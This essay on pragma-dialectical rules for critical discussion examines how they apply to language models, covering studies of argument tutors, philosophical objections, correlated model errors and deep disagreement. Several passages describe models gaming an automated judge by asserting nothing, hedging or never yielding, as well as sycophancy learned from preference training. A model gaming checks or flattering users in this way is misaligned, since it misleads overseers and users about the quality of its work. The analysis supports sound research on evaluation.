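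Musi and colleagues fault this reply at every stage of a critical discussion. In the confrontation stage, ChatGPT didn't question the child's position, for example by asking how old the child was. In the opening stage, it didn't ask why the child wanted a phone. Its arguments all supported one side, and the standpoint hadn't changed by the end.

This is a fair complaint about ChatGPT as a teacher, but ChatGPT probably didn't break any rule. The child asked for help persuading somebody else, so the child and ChatGPT had no difference of opinion to resolve. The theory applies better to the argument the child was about to have with the parents.

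Musi and colleagues propose a prompt that has one model play four "parrots" in conversation with the user:

- The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points and beliefs.
- The Cynical parrot attacks standpoints and arguments.
- The Eclectic parrot offers other perspectives.
- The Aristotelian parrot criticises weak reasoning and points out fallacies.

Musi and colleagues print short sample dialogues from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1. The dialogues show that models can play the roles, though Llama used only two of the four. They present the work as a position paper and did not compare users with and without the parrots, so they have no evidence that the parrots made anyone think more critically.

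One sample contains what looks like the kind of false alarm that fallacy detectors raise on sound arguments. The Socratic parrot asks why the child needs a phone, and the child answers, "All my friends have new smartphones, and mine is a bit old." Claude's Aristotelian parrot calls this an appeal to popularity. But the child was explaining a wish, and what friends own is relevant to whether a teenager feels left out. The Aristotelian parrot also ignores the better reason, that the phone is old. In general, the parrots almost always act as antagonists, asking questions and raising objections. They seldom have to defend a standpoint of their own, so the Obligation to Defend Rule is rarely tested.

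### A tutor that researchers did test

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot built on a similar idea. They first examined how GPT-4o argues without special help. One copy of GPT-4o played a teacher who had to show that a passage from a presidential debate was fallacious, and another played a student who defended it. Three people then read 100 of these dialogues, each up to ten rounds long, and recorded the teacher's faults, not all of which would breach the pragma-dialectical rules.

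| Fault | Share of dialogues | Would it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on one strategy, urging the student to consider the broader context | 90% | Obligation to Defend, if it took the place of an answer to a specific objection |
| Repeated the student's words without adding anything | 60% | Not by itself |
| Never explicitly challenged the student | 53% | No, because nobody has a duty to attack |
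| Named fallacies without explaining them | 43% | Language Use, if the student couldn't follow |
| Went off the subject, for instance by proposing policies | 35% | Relevance, if the teacher offered it as a defence |

The most common fault is replying to objections without making a claim that someone could test. In a philosophical discussion, for example, a model could answer every objection with the true statement that "there are many perspectives on personal identity."

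Shi and colleagues then compared three versions of the teacher in 1,000 dialogues each, using another model to judge whether each dialogue avoided eight faults. On average, the plain version avoided them 31.2% of the time, a version with the faults listed in its prompt 61.5%, and the third version, LFTutor, 84.5%. On each turn, LFTutor compares the student's reply with a stored list of disagreements, works out what the student's argument lacks, and picks one strategy to deal with it. A separate check then tests whether LFTutor's response follows the strategy, and LFTutor must rewrite the response if it doesn't.

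Much of the improvement came from the check. In a smaller test without it, the share of dialogues in which the teacher asked for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. This supports the earlier suggestion of putting a formal protocol over a model, although here the checker was also a language model. LFTutor may help less as models improve. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-4o, the plain version already did well, and LFTutor added only about 8 points.

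Telling a model what to avoid can also backfire or have no effect. The prompt with the list of faults warned the teacher against naming fallacies without explaining them, and the teacher then named them without explanation more often. In Lee's experiment, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B, at least with short replies.

### What training on the rules would achieve

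A developer could go beyond prompts and train a model on the rules, rewarding it whenever a checker finds no breach. The number of breaches would probably fall, but the arguments might not improve, because a model could score perfectly and still be useless to argue with. It could assert nothing, which would leave it nothing to defend. It could retract every standpoint at the first challenge, so that it never keeps one it should have given up. Or it could hedge every sentence, leaving almost nothing definite to record.

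Something similar happened to the teacher with the list of faults, without any training. It challenged the student at least once in 99.9% of dialogues, which was all the judge required for that item, but it kept to its position in only 48.1%. So in about half the dialogues, it challenged the student and also told them that the fallacious passage was sound.

A judge can also rate a model higher than people do. The judge passed LFTutor on varying its strategy in 91.2% of dialogues. Twenty people who argued with it rated it 2.15 out of 5 on the same point, where 1 meant that the fault appeared on every turn. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and people argue less predictably than simulated students do. Still, Shi and colleagues designed LFTutor around the faults that the judge checked for, and training a model against a judge would push it much more strongly toward whatever the judge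 rewards.

Some measures would reward the wrong behaviour. The judge counted it as a failure whenever the teacher agreed that the passage was valid, so a teacher that refused to yield to an excellent defence would pass, though the Concluding Rule requires it to yield. Lee ran into the same problem after altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The model no longer dropped any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not improve. Relying on users' approval would instead encourage models to yield too easily. Yang and colleagues cite research that links sycophancy to training on people's preferences, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

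*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied how far this kind of training carries over to new situations, using older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. The equivalent here might be to train a model to explain to people how a straw man or a dodged question affected their discussion. It is uncertain whether that would improve the model's own arguments, since arguing well is a different skill from behaving well.

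However a model was trained, the developer should audit it on disputes it hasn't seen, using measures it wasn't trained on. One such audit would suit philosophy because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One user insists, without giving reasons, that the traveller survives the trip to Mars, and in a separate conversation another user insists that the traveller dies. A model that ends up agreeing with both has changed its position without being given a reason in at least one of the conversations, whichever user is right. In a third conversation, the user raises the objection about two copies. A model that treats the objection exactly as it treated the insistence has only learned to hold its position regardless of the reasons it is given. Somebody would still have to judge whether the model answered the objection well enough.

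## The objection that rule-keeping does not justify a conclusion

Two models could be trained to follow every rule and still agree on a conclusion that neither had any good reason to believe. The philosophers Harvey Siegel and John Biro have raised this objection to pragma-dialectics since the early 1990s. The theory's defenders have replied several times, and the two sides now agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests.

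### A bad result without a fallacy

Ruth says octopuses can't feel pain, and Owen doubts it. They both accept that only animals with a backbone can feel pain, though neither has any evidence for this or has ever heard anyone question it. Ruth points out that octopuses have no backbone, and Owen withdraws his doubt, as the Concluding Rule requires. They have broken none of the ten rules, but they have no good reason to believe what they now agree on.

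The objection runs as follows:

1. The rules let the parties use any starting point they both accept, without defending it.
2. Two people may both accept a claim that neither has good reason to believe.
3. An argument that depends on such a claim gives them no good reason to believe its conclusion.
4. So two people can keep every rule and resolve their difference in favour of a standpoint they have no good reason to believe.
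5. A good argument gives people good reason to believe its conclusion.
6. So an argument can comply with every rule without being a good one.

Defenders of pragma-dialectics accept that a case like Ruth and Owen's can happen, but they deny that a theory of argumentation has to judge arguments by whether they give good reason for belief.

### Whether there are good reasons at all

The Münchhausen trilemma had led van Eemeren and Grootendorst to give up justification in favour of testing, so a rule that starting points must be justified would not fit their approach, even though it would seem to solve the problem.

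Siegel and Biro (2006), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, reply that "justification" can mean either settling a question for good or giving adequate support, which later evidence might overturn. They agree that nobody can do the first. Popper also rejected the second, writing that "there are no such things as good positive reasons". Siegel and Biro argue that van Eemeren and Grootendorst can't consistently agree with him, since they give reasons for their own theory. Popper had a similar difficulty, because if surviving tests gives nobody a reason to rely on a scientific theory, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer a tested theory to an untested one.

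In an example from the same paper, a white racist plans to vote for a black candidate who reminds him of his father. Another white racist talks him out of it by appealing to the prejudice they share. The two now agree, and they may have argued by the rules, but the prejudice doesn't justify his change of mind.

### Testing a standpoint without certifying it

In Biro and Siegel's original example, from 1992, two voters both think that the most handsome candidate should win. They disagree about which candidate that is, argue by the rules, and settle on one. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, call the argument acceptable by their standards, "absurd as the case may be". They think a theory of argumentation shouldn't rule out the voters' starting point in advance, because handsomeness might turn out to indicate political strength.

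That possibility doesn't help the two voters, who haven't discovered any such connection. The complaint was that they had no reason to believe their starting point, and that complaint would be fair even if the starting point were true.

Garssen and van Laar also make the better argument that people most need to argue when they have no agreed way of telling which claims are true, so a theory that first required true premises would be useless to them. They therefore leave the assessment of premises to the relevant disciplines and to the parties themselves. This suits philosophy, where a referee who rejected unjustified premises would have to take sides in the dispute.

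Defenders of pragma-dialectics acknowledge that a critical discussion tests only whether a standpoint can be defended against a particular antagonist who has accepted particular starting points, not whether it is acceptable in itself. They deny that this is relativism, because the rules stay the same and only the starting points vary from one pair of people to another.

Garssen and van Laar are stricter about reasoning than about premises. Biro and Siegel had also imagined two people who both accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of tails a fair coin is more likely to land heads. Garssen and van Laar say that parties who use a form of reasoning that lacks problem-validity reach at most a "pseudo-resolution", even if both accept the reasoning. But they judge a form of reasoning by how well it promotes criticism, not by whether it leads to truth, and it isn't clear why the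 gambler's fallacy would fail that test. It has a definite structure, and a critic can ask whether the run of tails really happened. The obvious reason to exclude it is that earlier tosses don't affect the next one, so the premise doesn't support the conclusion. Biro and Siegel wanted the theory to use reasons of this kind.

### What it takes to cope with criticism

Garssen and van Laar describe argumentation as "nothing more nor less than coping with criticism". In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, Siegel and Biro (2010) ask what counts as coping. Suppose someone says that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic replies that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another that it has many beautiful canals. Only the first reply, if true, is a serious criticism, because it gives a reason to believe that the claim is false. Siegel and Biro conclude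 that nobody can tell good criticism from bad without judging how well reasons support claims.

This is the basis of the dilemma in their title. If coping with criticism means answering it with good reasons, pragma-dialectics has adopted the view they defend. If it means only that the discussion followed the rules, or that one party gave in, it has nothing to do with whether that party should have given in.

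The dilemma is a good argument against treating criticism as separate from support. It is less damaging to the rules, since the Argument Scheme Rule already requires good answers to critical questions, and somebody has to judge those answers. Siegel and Biro also say that Garssen and van Laar have "in effect" conceded the main objection. Garssen and van Laar did concede that parties who keep the rules can end up with an unjustified standpoint. But they had said that the theory was not meant to prevent this, so they conceded a limit to the theory without conceding that it fails by its own standard.

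One of Garssen and van Laar's examples suggests how an outsider could use the result of a discussion. Somebody defends a claim in one discussion, and somebody defends its denial in another. Both discussions start from propositions that the outsider accepts and include everything the outsider considers relevant, and the participants break no rules. If the defence of the claim succeeds and the defence of its denial fails, the outsider will probably prefer the claim. Siegel and Biro object that a person's conviction doesn't measure an argument's quality. Still, an outsider who has good reason to accept the starting points seems to learn something from the two results, although one who accepts them for no reason is no better off than Owen.

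### Agreement as the wrong aim

In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, the philosopher Christoph Lumer (2006) traces the problem to the goal of resolving differences of opinion. He argues that resolving them matters because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and false beliefs lead to bad decisions. Agreement is therefore useful only if it removes the error. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst had warned that people who don't resolve their differences may become intellectually isolated, but Lumer replies that people have sometimes been isolated because they were right, as Galileo was.

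Lumer borrows a joke from the philosopher Alvin Goldman to show that agreement can't be the whole aim. The most effective way to reach agreement might be to hire a mediator who secretly finds out which party gives in more easily and then concentrates on persuading that one. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would never allow this. Their rules require logic, relevant argument and shared methods of checking facts, which make sense for people who want to get things right but often make it harder just to agree. Lumer therefore proposes "justified consensus" as the aim, in which the parties ideally share both the conclusion and a justification for it.

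The theory requires resolution "on the merits", which already rules out the mediator, so the joke works better against the bare aim of agreement than against the full theory. Lumer's more serious complaint is that the rules can make someone give up a belief that *is* justified. Suppose Ruth, a marine biologist, says that octopuses feel pain and cites experiments. If Owen accepts neither the experiments nor any method of checking them, she can't defend her standpoint from what they share, and she may have to retract it. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, calls this "a dictatorship of the ignorant". Ruth may go on believing her claim privately, because the rules cover only public commitments, but she will have lost the discussion. A language model that knew more than its user would be in the same position.

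### Does agreement tend towards truth?

In 2010 David Botting, who is not a member of the Amsterdam school, tried to link the theory to truth, a link its own defenders had disclaimed. According to Lumer, Botting claimed that a standpoint everyone in a dispute agrees on will generally be epistemically sound, because people bring accumulated experience to their discussions and bad assumptions eventually conflict with what they see. For instance, two gamblers who share the gambler's fallacy will notice that their predictions keep failing.

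Lumer answers that most gamblers only believe that heads has become more *likely*, which is much harder to refute. Suppose they put the chance of heads after five tails in a row at 55%. They would need to see what followed about 400 such runs to distinguish 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence. Only one toss in 32 comes after five straight tails, so this would take nearly 13,000 tosses. They could learn some probability theory instead, but the rules don't require them to.

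Botting also relied on the history of science, in which communities revise their methods and make progress. Lumer replies that ordinary discussions lack most of what makes this possible, such as trained experts and written results that anyone can look up. Even in science, he says, progress comes from using better methods, not from agreeing to use them. He allows that a consensus reached under the rules may be right slightly more than half the time, but he credits this to the many people who reason well anyway and not to the rules. This slightly overstates his case, since a rule against silencing people presumably brings out some errors. Neither philosopher offers data on how often rule-keeping leads people to the truth.

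### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

Van Eemeren replied in 2012 that the objection missed the point. He wrote that it is sometimes hard to tell with certainty that a standpoint is untrue, and that the theory aims at the best method of resolving differences on the merits. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, answers that he asked only for support, not for certainty or even truth. He also thinks that "on the merits" adds nothing, because in pragma-dialectics a resolution has merit if it follows rules that work and that the parties accept. By that standard, a resolution can have merit even if the reasons given for it are worthless.

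Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, says that Siegel has misread the theory. He says that surviving a critical discussion "by no means" shows that a standpoint is justified, only that the parties tested it and it held up. He also denies that the theory ignores the quality of reasoning. If both parties overlook a logical mistake, they have reached a "quasi-resolution", which someone usually discovers afterwards or from outside the discussion. The theory therefore recognises mistakes that neither party has noticed, provided they are mistakes in reasoning.

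Garssen argues that false or unjustified premises are different because no theory of argumentation has criteria for identifying true or justified beliefs *infallibly*. This doesn't answer Siegel, who also rejects infallibility. Doctors can't identify diseases infallibly, but they can tell a well-supported diagnosis from a guess. Garssen makes a stronger point when he says that methods of checking premises differ by field, and that one often has to ask an expert.

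Siegel (2024) continues the discussion in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, asking what the point of the test is if surviving it gives no reason to accept a standpoint. An opponent could agree that the standpoint is tenable and still ask why that matters. Popper's view that no good reasons exist makes the problem worse, because failing the test then gives nobody a reason to *reject* a standpoint either. That makes it hard to explain why the Concluding Rule obliges anyone to give way.

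That is a strong argument against combining the rules with Popper's strictest doctrine, but a developer could keep the rules, drop the doctrine, and say that surviving good criticism is some reason to accept a claim, though never a conclusive one. The octopus example would remain a problem, because Owen did not criticize the premise that needed criticism.

Siegel considers it a conceptual truth that arguments are supposed to provide good reasons for belief. Lumer (2023), in *Justifying the epistemological theory of argumentation*, agrees with Siegel's conclusion but denies that the meaning of "argument" can establish it, and thinks the case has to rest on what good arguments do for people. Lumer's approach seems better for AI systems, because whoever sets up a discussion between models can decide what it is for. If they want conclusions worth believing, the objection applies whatever the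 word "argument" means.

| Who | What they grant | What they still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Garssen and van Laar | Parties may properly argue from a starting point that outsiders find absurd | That this makes the theory relativistic or merely descriptive |
| Garssen | Surviving the test doesn't justify a standpoint | That the theory neglects the quality of reasoning |
| Siegel and Biro | The rules set a real standard for discussions, and a good argument needn't prove its conclusion true | That this standard shows which arguments are good |
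| Botting | The duty to retract is too strict, and other rules might lead to truth more often | That agreement under the present rules is unconnected with truth |
| Lumer | Agreement under the rules may be right more often than not | That the rules are what makes it right |

### Reopening the question

The strongest defence of pragma-dialectics is that, as Garssen and van Laar point out, anyone can make any starting point the subject of another discussion. If somebody doubts that only animals with a backbone can feel pain, Ruth has to defend that claim like any other.

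She will need new starting points. She might say that pain requires a brain built like a mammal's, and if her opponent accepts that, the second discussion can end there. Otherwise they need a third discussion. The regress stops when the parties reach something they both accept, so where it stops depends on who is arguing, and it can stop at once if they share a mistaken belief.

Siegel and Biro hold that a chain of reasons may stop at a claim that has enough evidence behind it, provided there is no good reason to doubt it. Someone who watched the 2010 World Cup final and read about it can stop at the claim that the Netherlands lost, whether or not anybody has challenged it. Lumer adds that some justifications, such as observation, don't rest on further premises.

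In most conversations the two stopping points coincide, because people tend to challenge what they have reason to doubt. They differ when there is a good reason for doubt that neither party knows about. Garssen and van Laar would ask who decides whether the evidence is sufficient when the matter is contentious. That question has no easy answer in philosophy, but the lack of one doesn't make Ruth and Owen's premise any better supported.

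So the defence shows only that somebody *could* expose a bad starting point. How much this matters depends on who the next antagonist is likely to be. A claim that biologists, farmers and philosophers have all challenged has been tested by people with different information. If every antagonist has read the same books as Ruth, reopening the question may change nothing.

### Two models with the same blind spot

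Two language models may be in that position, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Errors common in that text may become starting points for both. Two copies of one model are the extreme case, although a copy might still object if the organiser told it to play the antagonist.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and the models chose evenly among the three wrong ones, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,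 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, so a third model may also miss what the first two missed.

The models in both studies are old now, and their questions had known answers, so nobody can read off a rate for philosophy. Shared training data may not be the only cause either, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement less informative. Suppose two models each judge whether a claim is true. Let $e$ be how often each of them is wrong, and $c$ the chance that one is wrong when the other is. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

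$$\frac{1-2e+ec}{1-2e+2ec}.$$

Suppose each model is wrong about 20% of such claims, so the error rate $e$ is 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance $c$ that one model is wrong when the other is wrong is also 0.2, and the models are right 94% of the time when they agree. If $c$ is 0.7, that falls to 84%. If they always err together, it is 80%, the same as for one model. These values are only illustrations. In philosophy nobody knows $e$ or $c$, so an organiser can't calculate how likely two models are to be right when they agree, but has good reason not to treat them as independent sources.

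Two models can follow every rule of critical discussion and still reach a false conclusion if they share a false premise. The antagonist can expose a weak argument by questioning it, but it won't question a premise it has already accepted. The transcript may even look more convincing because the models argued carefully about everything else.

### A rule for starting points

The most direct remedy is a rule that every starting point must be justified. A checker could apply it to some factual claims by using the standards of the relevant field, as Garssen and van Laar's division of labour suggests, for example by looking up what biologists have found about octopuses. But it couldn't do the same for Williams's principle in the Mars dispute, that whether a future person is me must not depend on what happens to anyone else. It would have to judge the philosophical question itself, so this version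 of the rule would not be checkable in the disputes where it is most needed.

A strict version, in which models had to justify every premise before using it, would also leave them very little to argue from, and they would seldom get to the question. Lumer wants rules of reasoning that lead to acceptable beliefs, produce the information people need, and don't take too much effort to follow. He notes that maximising one of these qualities worsens the others.

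A more modest rule would require the parties to cite a source for each shared starting point that the argument uses, or to label it as an intuition or an assumption. When they state their conclusion, they would also have to list any starting points that have no source. A program can check from the log whether each starting point has a citation or a label. Checking that a source exists and says what the parties claim takes a search and some interpretation. Whether the source is good enough is a judgement about the subject, but, as Garssen notes, the Argument Scheme Rule already covers appeals to experts.

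Because disclosing a premise doesn't make anyone challenge it, an organiser could also require a third party to question every unsupported starting point once before the discussion closes. A single round would prevent a regress, and a checker could confirm that the questions were asked and answered. The third party should be a person with relevant knowledge or a system that can search for contrary evidence, because the correlated errors suggest that a model from another developer may not be different enough. The organiser could test the arrangement by planting false factual starting points and counting how many are accepted, although this wouldn't show how well it handles philosophical ones.

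Under the disclosure rule, Ruth and Owen would have to say that octopuses don't feel pain *if* only animals with a backbone can, and that they have no source for the claim about backbones. They could not simply report that octopuses don't feel pain. They have good reason to believe the conditional statement, and anyone who knows something about octopuses can see which part of it to dispute.

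## What philosophical exchange needs beyond the rules

Ruth and Owen reached a bad conclusion about octopuses because they shared a bad starting point. In other disputes the parties share too little. A protagonist must argue from a starting point the antagonist also accepts, and in some well-known moral disputes such starting points are hard to find.

### When the parties share too little

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) shows how much agreement an ordinary argument depends on. In his example, a driver wants to pick up the fish last, and a passenger says they should go to the supermarket last because the ice cream will melt. Neither mentions that fresh fish is better than stinking fish, but the argument wouldn't work if they disagreed about it. People who argue also need to agree on how to settle disputes, as when two people who disagree about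 a baseball statistic look it up in the record book.

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between background commitments of this kind, which he calls framework propositions. Both parties to a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and careful, whereas a quarrel that continues only because one party is stubborn isn't deep. For example, two people may agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat, when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral status of a person. In his other main example, opponents of affirmative action quotas assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Fogelin doubts that bringing these assumptions into the open would help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs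 and ways of living. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement.

Under the fifteen-rule procedure, a protagonist doesn't have to defend a standpoint if the parties can't agree on any starting points. People in a deep disagreement can therefore give up without breaking a rule, but the rules don't cover what else they could do.

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, uses van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules to answer Fogelin. On this view, people need a common language and a shared commitment to arguing properly, but no shared beliefs about the subject. Even the record book can be challenged by someone who has found many errors in the same publisher's books, and the two can then argue about how reliable the publisher is. Framework propositions may be interconnected, but people can take one at a time and ask for reasons.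 Phillips grants that this is hard and slow, and that two doctors who must make an urgent decision may have no time for it, but considers these difficulties practical.

This shows that the argument can continue, but not that it can be resolved, because a shared procedure supplies no premises. Under the fifteen rules, a defence succeeds only if it eventually rests on something both parties accept, so two people could question each other politely for years without either succeeding. Phillips would reply that arguments often work slowly, and compares changing a belief to wiggling a loose tooth for weeks before it comes out.

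The philosopher Richard Feldman argued that two people whose evidence is evenly balanced should both suspend judgement. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that this removes the disagreement without making any progress on the issue. If one person gives up the claim that a fetus is a person and the other gives up the claim that it isn't, they now agree only that it either is or isn't. The same objection applies to pragma-dialectics. By the theory's definition, both halves of their mixed difference of opinion are resolved, because each person has retracted the standpoint they defended.

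A more promising approach, which Henderson mentions as a rhetorical strategy, is to argue from what the *other* side accepts. Suppose Owen says that only individuals have moral claims. Ruth could ask whether one country can owe another compensation after everyone who fought in the war has died. If he says yes, he already accepts that some groups can have claims, and she can ask why social groups are different. Ruth needn't believe anything about war debts herself. If Owen says no, she has lost nothing and can look for something else he accepts, though she may not find it.

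If she doesn't, they could stop trying to persuade each other and negotiate. van Laar and Krabbe (2016), in *Reply to David Godden's Commentary on "Splitting a Difference of Opinion"*, say that a compromise settles a dispute without resolving it. Two legislators who disagree about the moral status of the fetus might agree on a time limit for abortions while each still thinks a different law would be better. Van Laar and Krabbe acknowledge that their account can't simply be extended to disputes with no practical side. The legislators can't split the difference on whether a fetus is a person. But scholars sometimes have practical decisions to make, such as how to define a term in a handbook chapter they are writing together, and each may concede something to finish on time. They would commit what van Laar and Krabbe call the Fallacy of Middle Ground if they later treated the agreed definition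 as one they had shown to be right. A language model that mediates between two philosophers could make the same mistake, so the log should record whether the parties resolved their difference or only settled it.

Fogelin gives good reason to expect that many discussions held under the rules will end without a resolution, though he hasn't shown that the rules are wrong for deep disagreements. Ending that way need not count as a failure. *Reasonable Non-Agreement In Critical Discussions* (2010) finds passages in the pragma-dialectical literature which suggest that parties can reasonably finish without agreeing. An organiser could ask them to end by writing down the claim they disagree on, in words that both accept.

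The two sides should first check that they aren't just using a word differently. In one of Phillips's examples, James says that God doesn't exist and Aretha says that God does. Both believe that a spirit unifies the universe, and neither believes that anyone created it. But James uses "God" to mean a creator and Aretha uses it to mean the unifying spirit, so they hardly disagree, even though they seem to disagree deeply.

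### When nobody has a standpoint to defend

Ruth and Owen wonder what a lie is. Ruth suggests that it is a false statement, and Owen points out that someone who gives wrong directions by mistake hasn't lied. She suggests a statement that the speaker believes to be false. He mentions actors, who say things they believe to be false without lying. She adds that the speaker must mean to deceive somebody, and he thinks of a boy who denies what the whole class watched him do and doesn't expect anyone to believe him. After an hour they have no definition, but they can tell lying apart from being wrong, and perhaps from trying to deceive.

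Ruth and Owen had a good hour of philosophy, but it doesn't look much like a critical discussion, because they had no difference of opinion when they began. *Dialogue types and argumentative behaviors* (2014) lists six main types of dialogue that Douglas Walton and Krabbe distinguished: persuasion, inquiry, information seeking, negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue (quarrelling). The types differ in what starts the argument and in its main goal. Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinions, as a critical discussion does, while inquiry starts from the lack of a proof, which the participants work together to find.

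Walton's inquiry doesn't quite fit the conversation about lying either, since neither participant expected to prove anything. In *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, Blair (2006) calls arguing to find something out "epistemic investigation" and distinguishes it from Walton's inquiry, which aims at proof. Blair asks whether the critical discussion model applies to such investigations. If it doesn't, the theory covers less than its proponents claim.

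A pragma-dialectician could reply that Ruth and Owen held several very short critical discussions. Each definition was a standpoint, each counterexample was a criticism, and Ruth retracted each definition when she couldn't defend it. The rules concern only what she said, so it doesn't matter that she never firmly believed any of the definitions. People can also agree to take on the roles, so one person could test a view that nobody holds by defending it.

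This is a good reply about testing, and much published philosophy does defend a thesis against possible critics. But the rules leave out the work of thinking of the next definition, which made the conversation worthwhile. An antagonist who says "No, but what if we added an intention to deceive?" has done more than the role requires, and the rules don't encourage it. It is also misleading to describe the results here as wins and losses, because Ruth "lost" every round and each loss taught them something.

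Commitments cause a more practical problem. Suppose system A has claimed that whoever has someone's memory and character is that person. A and another system, B, then explore an idea neither believes, that nobody survives a night's sleep and a new person wakes up each morning with the old one's memories. A works out that nobody would then be bound by yesterday's promises, and B asks whether anyone would have a reason to save for retirement. A record keeper that could log claims only as assertions would attribute the claim about sleep to A and report that A had contradicted its earlier claim.

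A label for suppositions would prevent this. A party could suppose something without having to defend it, and the log would keep the supposition's consequences separate from the party's assertions. If the party later wanted to assert the view, it would have to say so openly. A program could apply this norm as easily as it applies the norms for asserting and retracting, but it couldn't determine whether the exploration was worth doing.

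### Keeping the rules and missing the point

Now suppose Ruth argues that nobody has free will, because everything people do has causes that go back to before they were born. She most needs to explain why an act with causes can't be free. Owen asks instead whether sneezing counts as something people do. She answers, and he asks about hiccups. He has kept every rule, since he may doubt whatever he likes and hasn't asked the same question twice, but he hasn't questioned the weakest part of her argument.

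Van Eemeren and Grootendorst said that their rules are necessary but not sufficient for resolving differences, and they left the rest to the higher-order conditions. Gascón (2017), in *Brothers in arms*, argues that a theory of virtues should spell out the conditions that concern arguers' attitudes and abilities. His candidates include intellectual humility, alertness to one's own biases, and "intellectual vitality", the energy to look into both sides of an issue.

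One of Gascón's reasons is that people can't always follow the rules just by trying. The Validity Rule requires them to recognise a valid argument, and they are worse at this when they have an opinion about the conclusion. In an experiment that the psychologist Jonathan Evans reports, people judging whether conclusions followed from their premises accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. In another study that Gascón describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups thought less of the study that contradicted their view.

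People tend to notice bias in others and miss it in themselves. This makes it tempting to dismiss an opponent as biased, which can break the Freedom Rule. Gascón doubts that it is realistic to ask people to keep such opinions to themselves. *Dialectical Ideal And Dialectical Training* (2006) observes that most people find the ten rules very hard to follow, even with good intentions and in favourable conditions. It recommends practising in a competitive debating format developed at the University of Tübingen.

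Gascón's other reason concerns how people behave from one discussion to the next. The Freedom Rule allows someone who has just failed to defend a standpoint to put it to the same person again. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst noticed this and remarked that the other person might reasonably decline to start again. A philosopher who concedes an objection in one discussion and repeats the refuted argument in the next may follow the rules in both. Gascón thinks such behaviour shows a vice that a theory of single discussions can't describe.

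Defenders of pragma-dialectics can answer that ambition will often produce the same behavior as virtue. An antagonist who wants to win will look for the best objection, so Owen has a reason to drop the hiccups. That is plausible for rivals at a conference, but less plausible for friends, or for two language models that nobody has given a reason to win. An antagonist who wants to win also has no reason to point out a better argument for the other side, which a good colleague in philosophy often does.

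Gascón seems to be right that good discussions need more than the rules. He also sensibly rejects judging an argument by the character of the person who gave it, because an arrogant or dogmatic person can produce a good argument. Virtues are habits that show up over many discussions.

A developer can watch a language model argue a thousand times in an afternoon, which would be hard to do with a person. The developer could repeat Evans's experiment with philosophical arguments, half for conclusions the model usually accepts and half for conclusions it usually rejects, and check whether it judges validity equally well in both halves. To find out whether a model raises serious objections, the developer could collect the standard objections to a thesis from reference works and count how often the model raises at least one of them. A model might score well by reciting the literature, and the count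 would miss good objections that are new. It would still distinguish a model that raises serious objections about causes and freedom from one that raises trivial objections about hiccups.

### The same move in a courtroom and a seminar

Even fair-minded people usually want to persuade each other. Pragma-dialecticians added this to their theory as strategic manoeuvring, which means trying to be effective while staying, or seeming to stay, reasonable. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, it happens at every stage of a discussion. When Ruth argues that eating meat is wrong, she might present the issue as one of cruelty, begin by getting Owen to accept that pain is bad, talk about pigs before oysters, and state her conclusion as strongly as she can. None of this is a fallacy, but her manoeuvring would "derail", as van Eemeren and Garssen put it, if she broke a rule, for example by refusing to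 discuss oysters when Owen asked about them.

Van Eemeren and Garssen use different names for a type of move and its fallacious use. An *ad hominem*, for example, is a personal attack that breaks a rule. Personal attacks lie on a continuum from clearly sound to clearly fallacious. In a seminar on abortion, Ruth might say to Owen, "You've never been pregnant." If he has just claimed to know what pregnancy is like, this is a fair reply. If he has asked whether a fetus has interests, it comes close to telling him to be quiet. If he has said that an unwanted pregnancy is a small burden, it is somewhere in between, because his lack of experience is relevant to the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

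The setting matters as well. A question about a witness's reliability suits a criminal trial better than an academic debate. *Reasonableness in context* reconciles such differences with a single set of rules by separating rules from criteria. A rule sets out what people must or must not do, and a criterion determines what counts as breaking it. In the British House of Commons, members can be asked to answer for their party's central policies even if they have never mentioned them. Attacking a member over such a policy isn't a straw man, because the criterion for having put forward a standpoint is wider there, though the Standpoint Rule itself is the same. Some criteria apply in every setting. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of misquoting an authority, which is always a fallacy.

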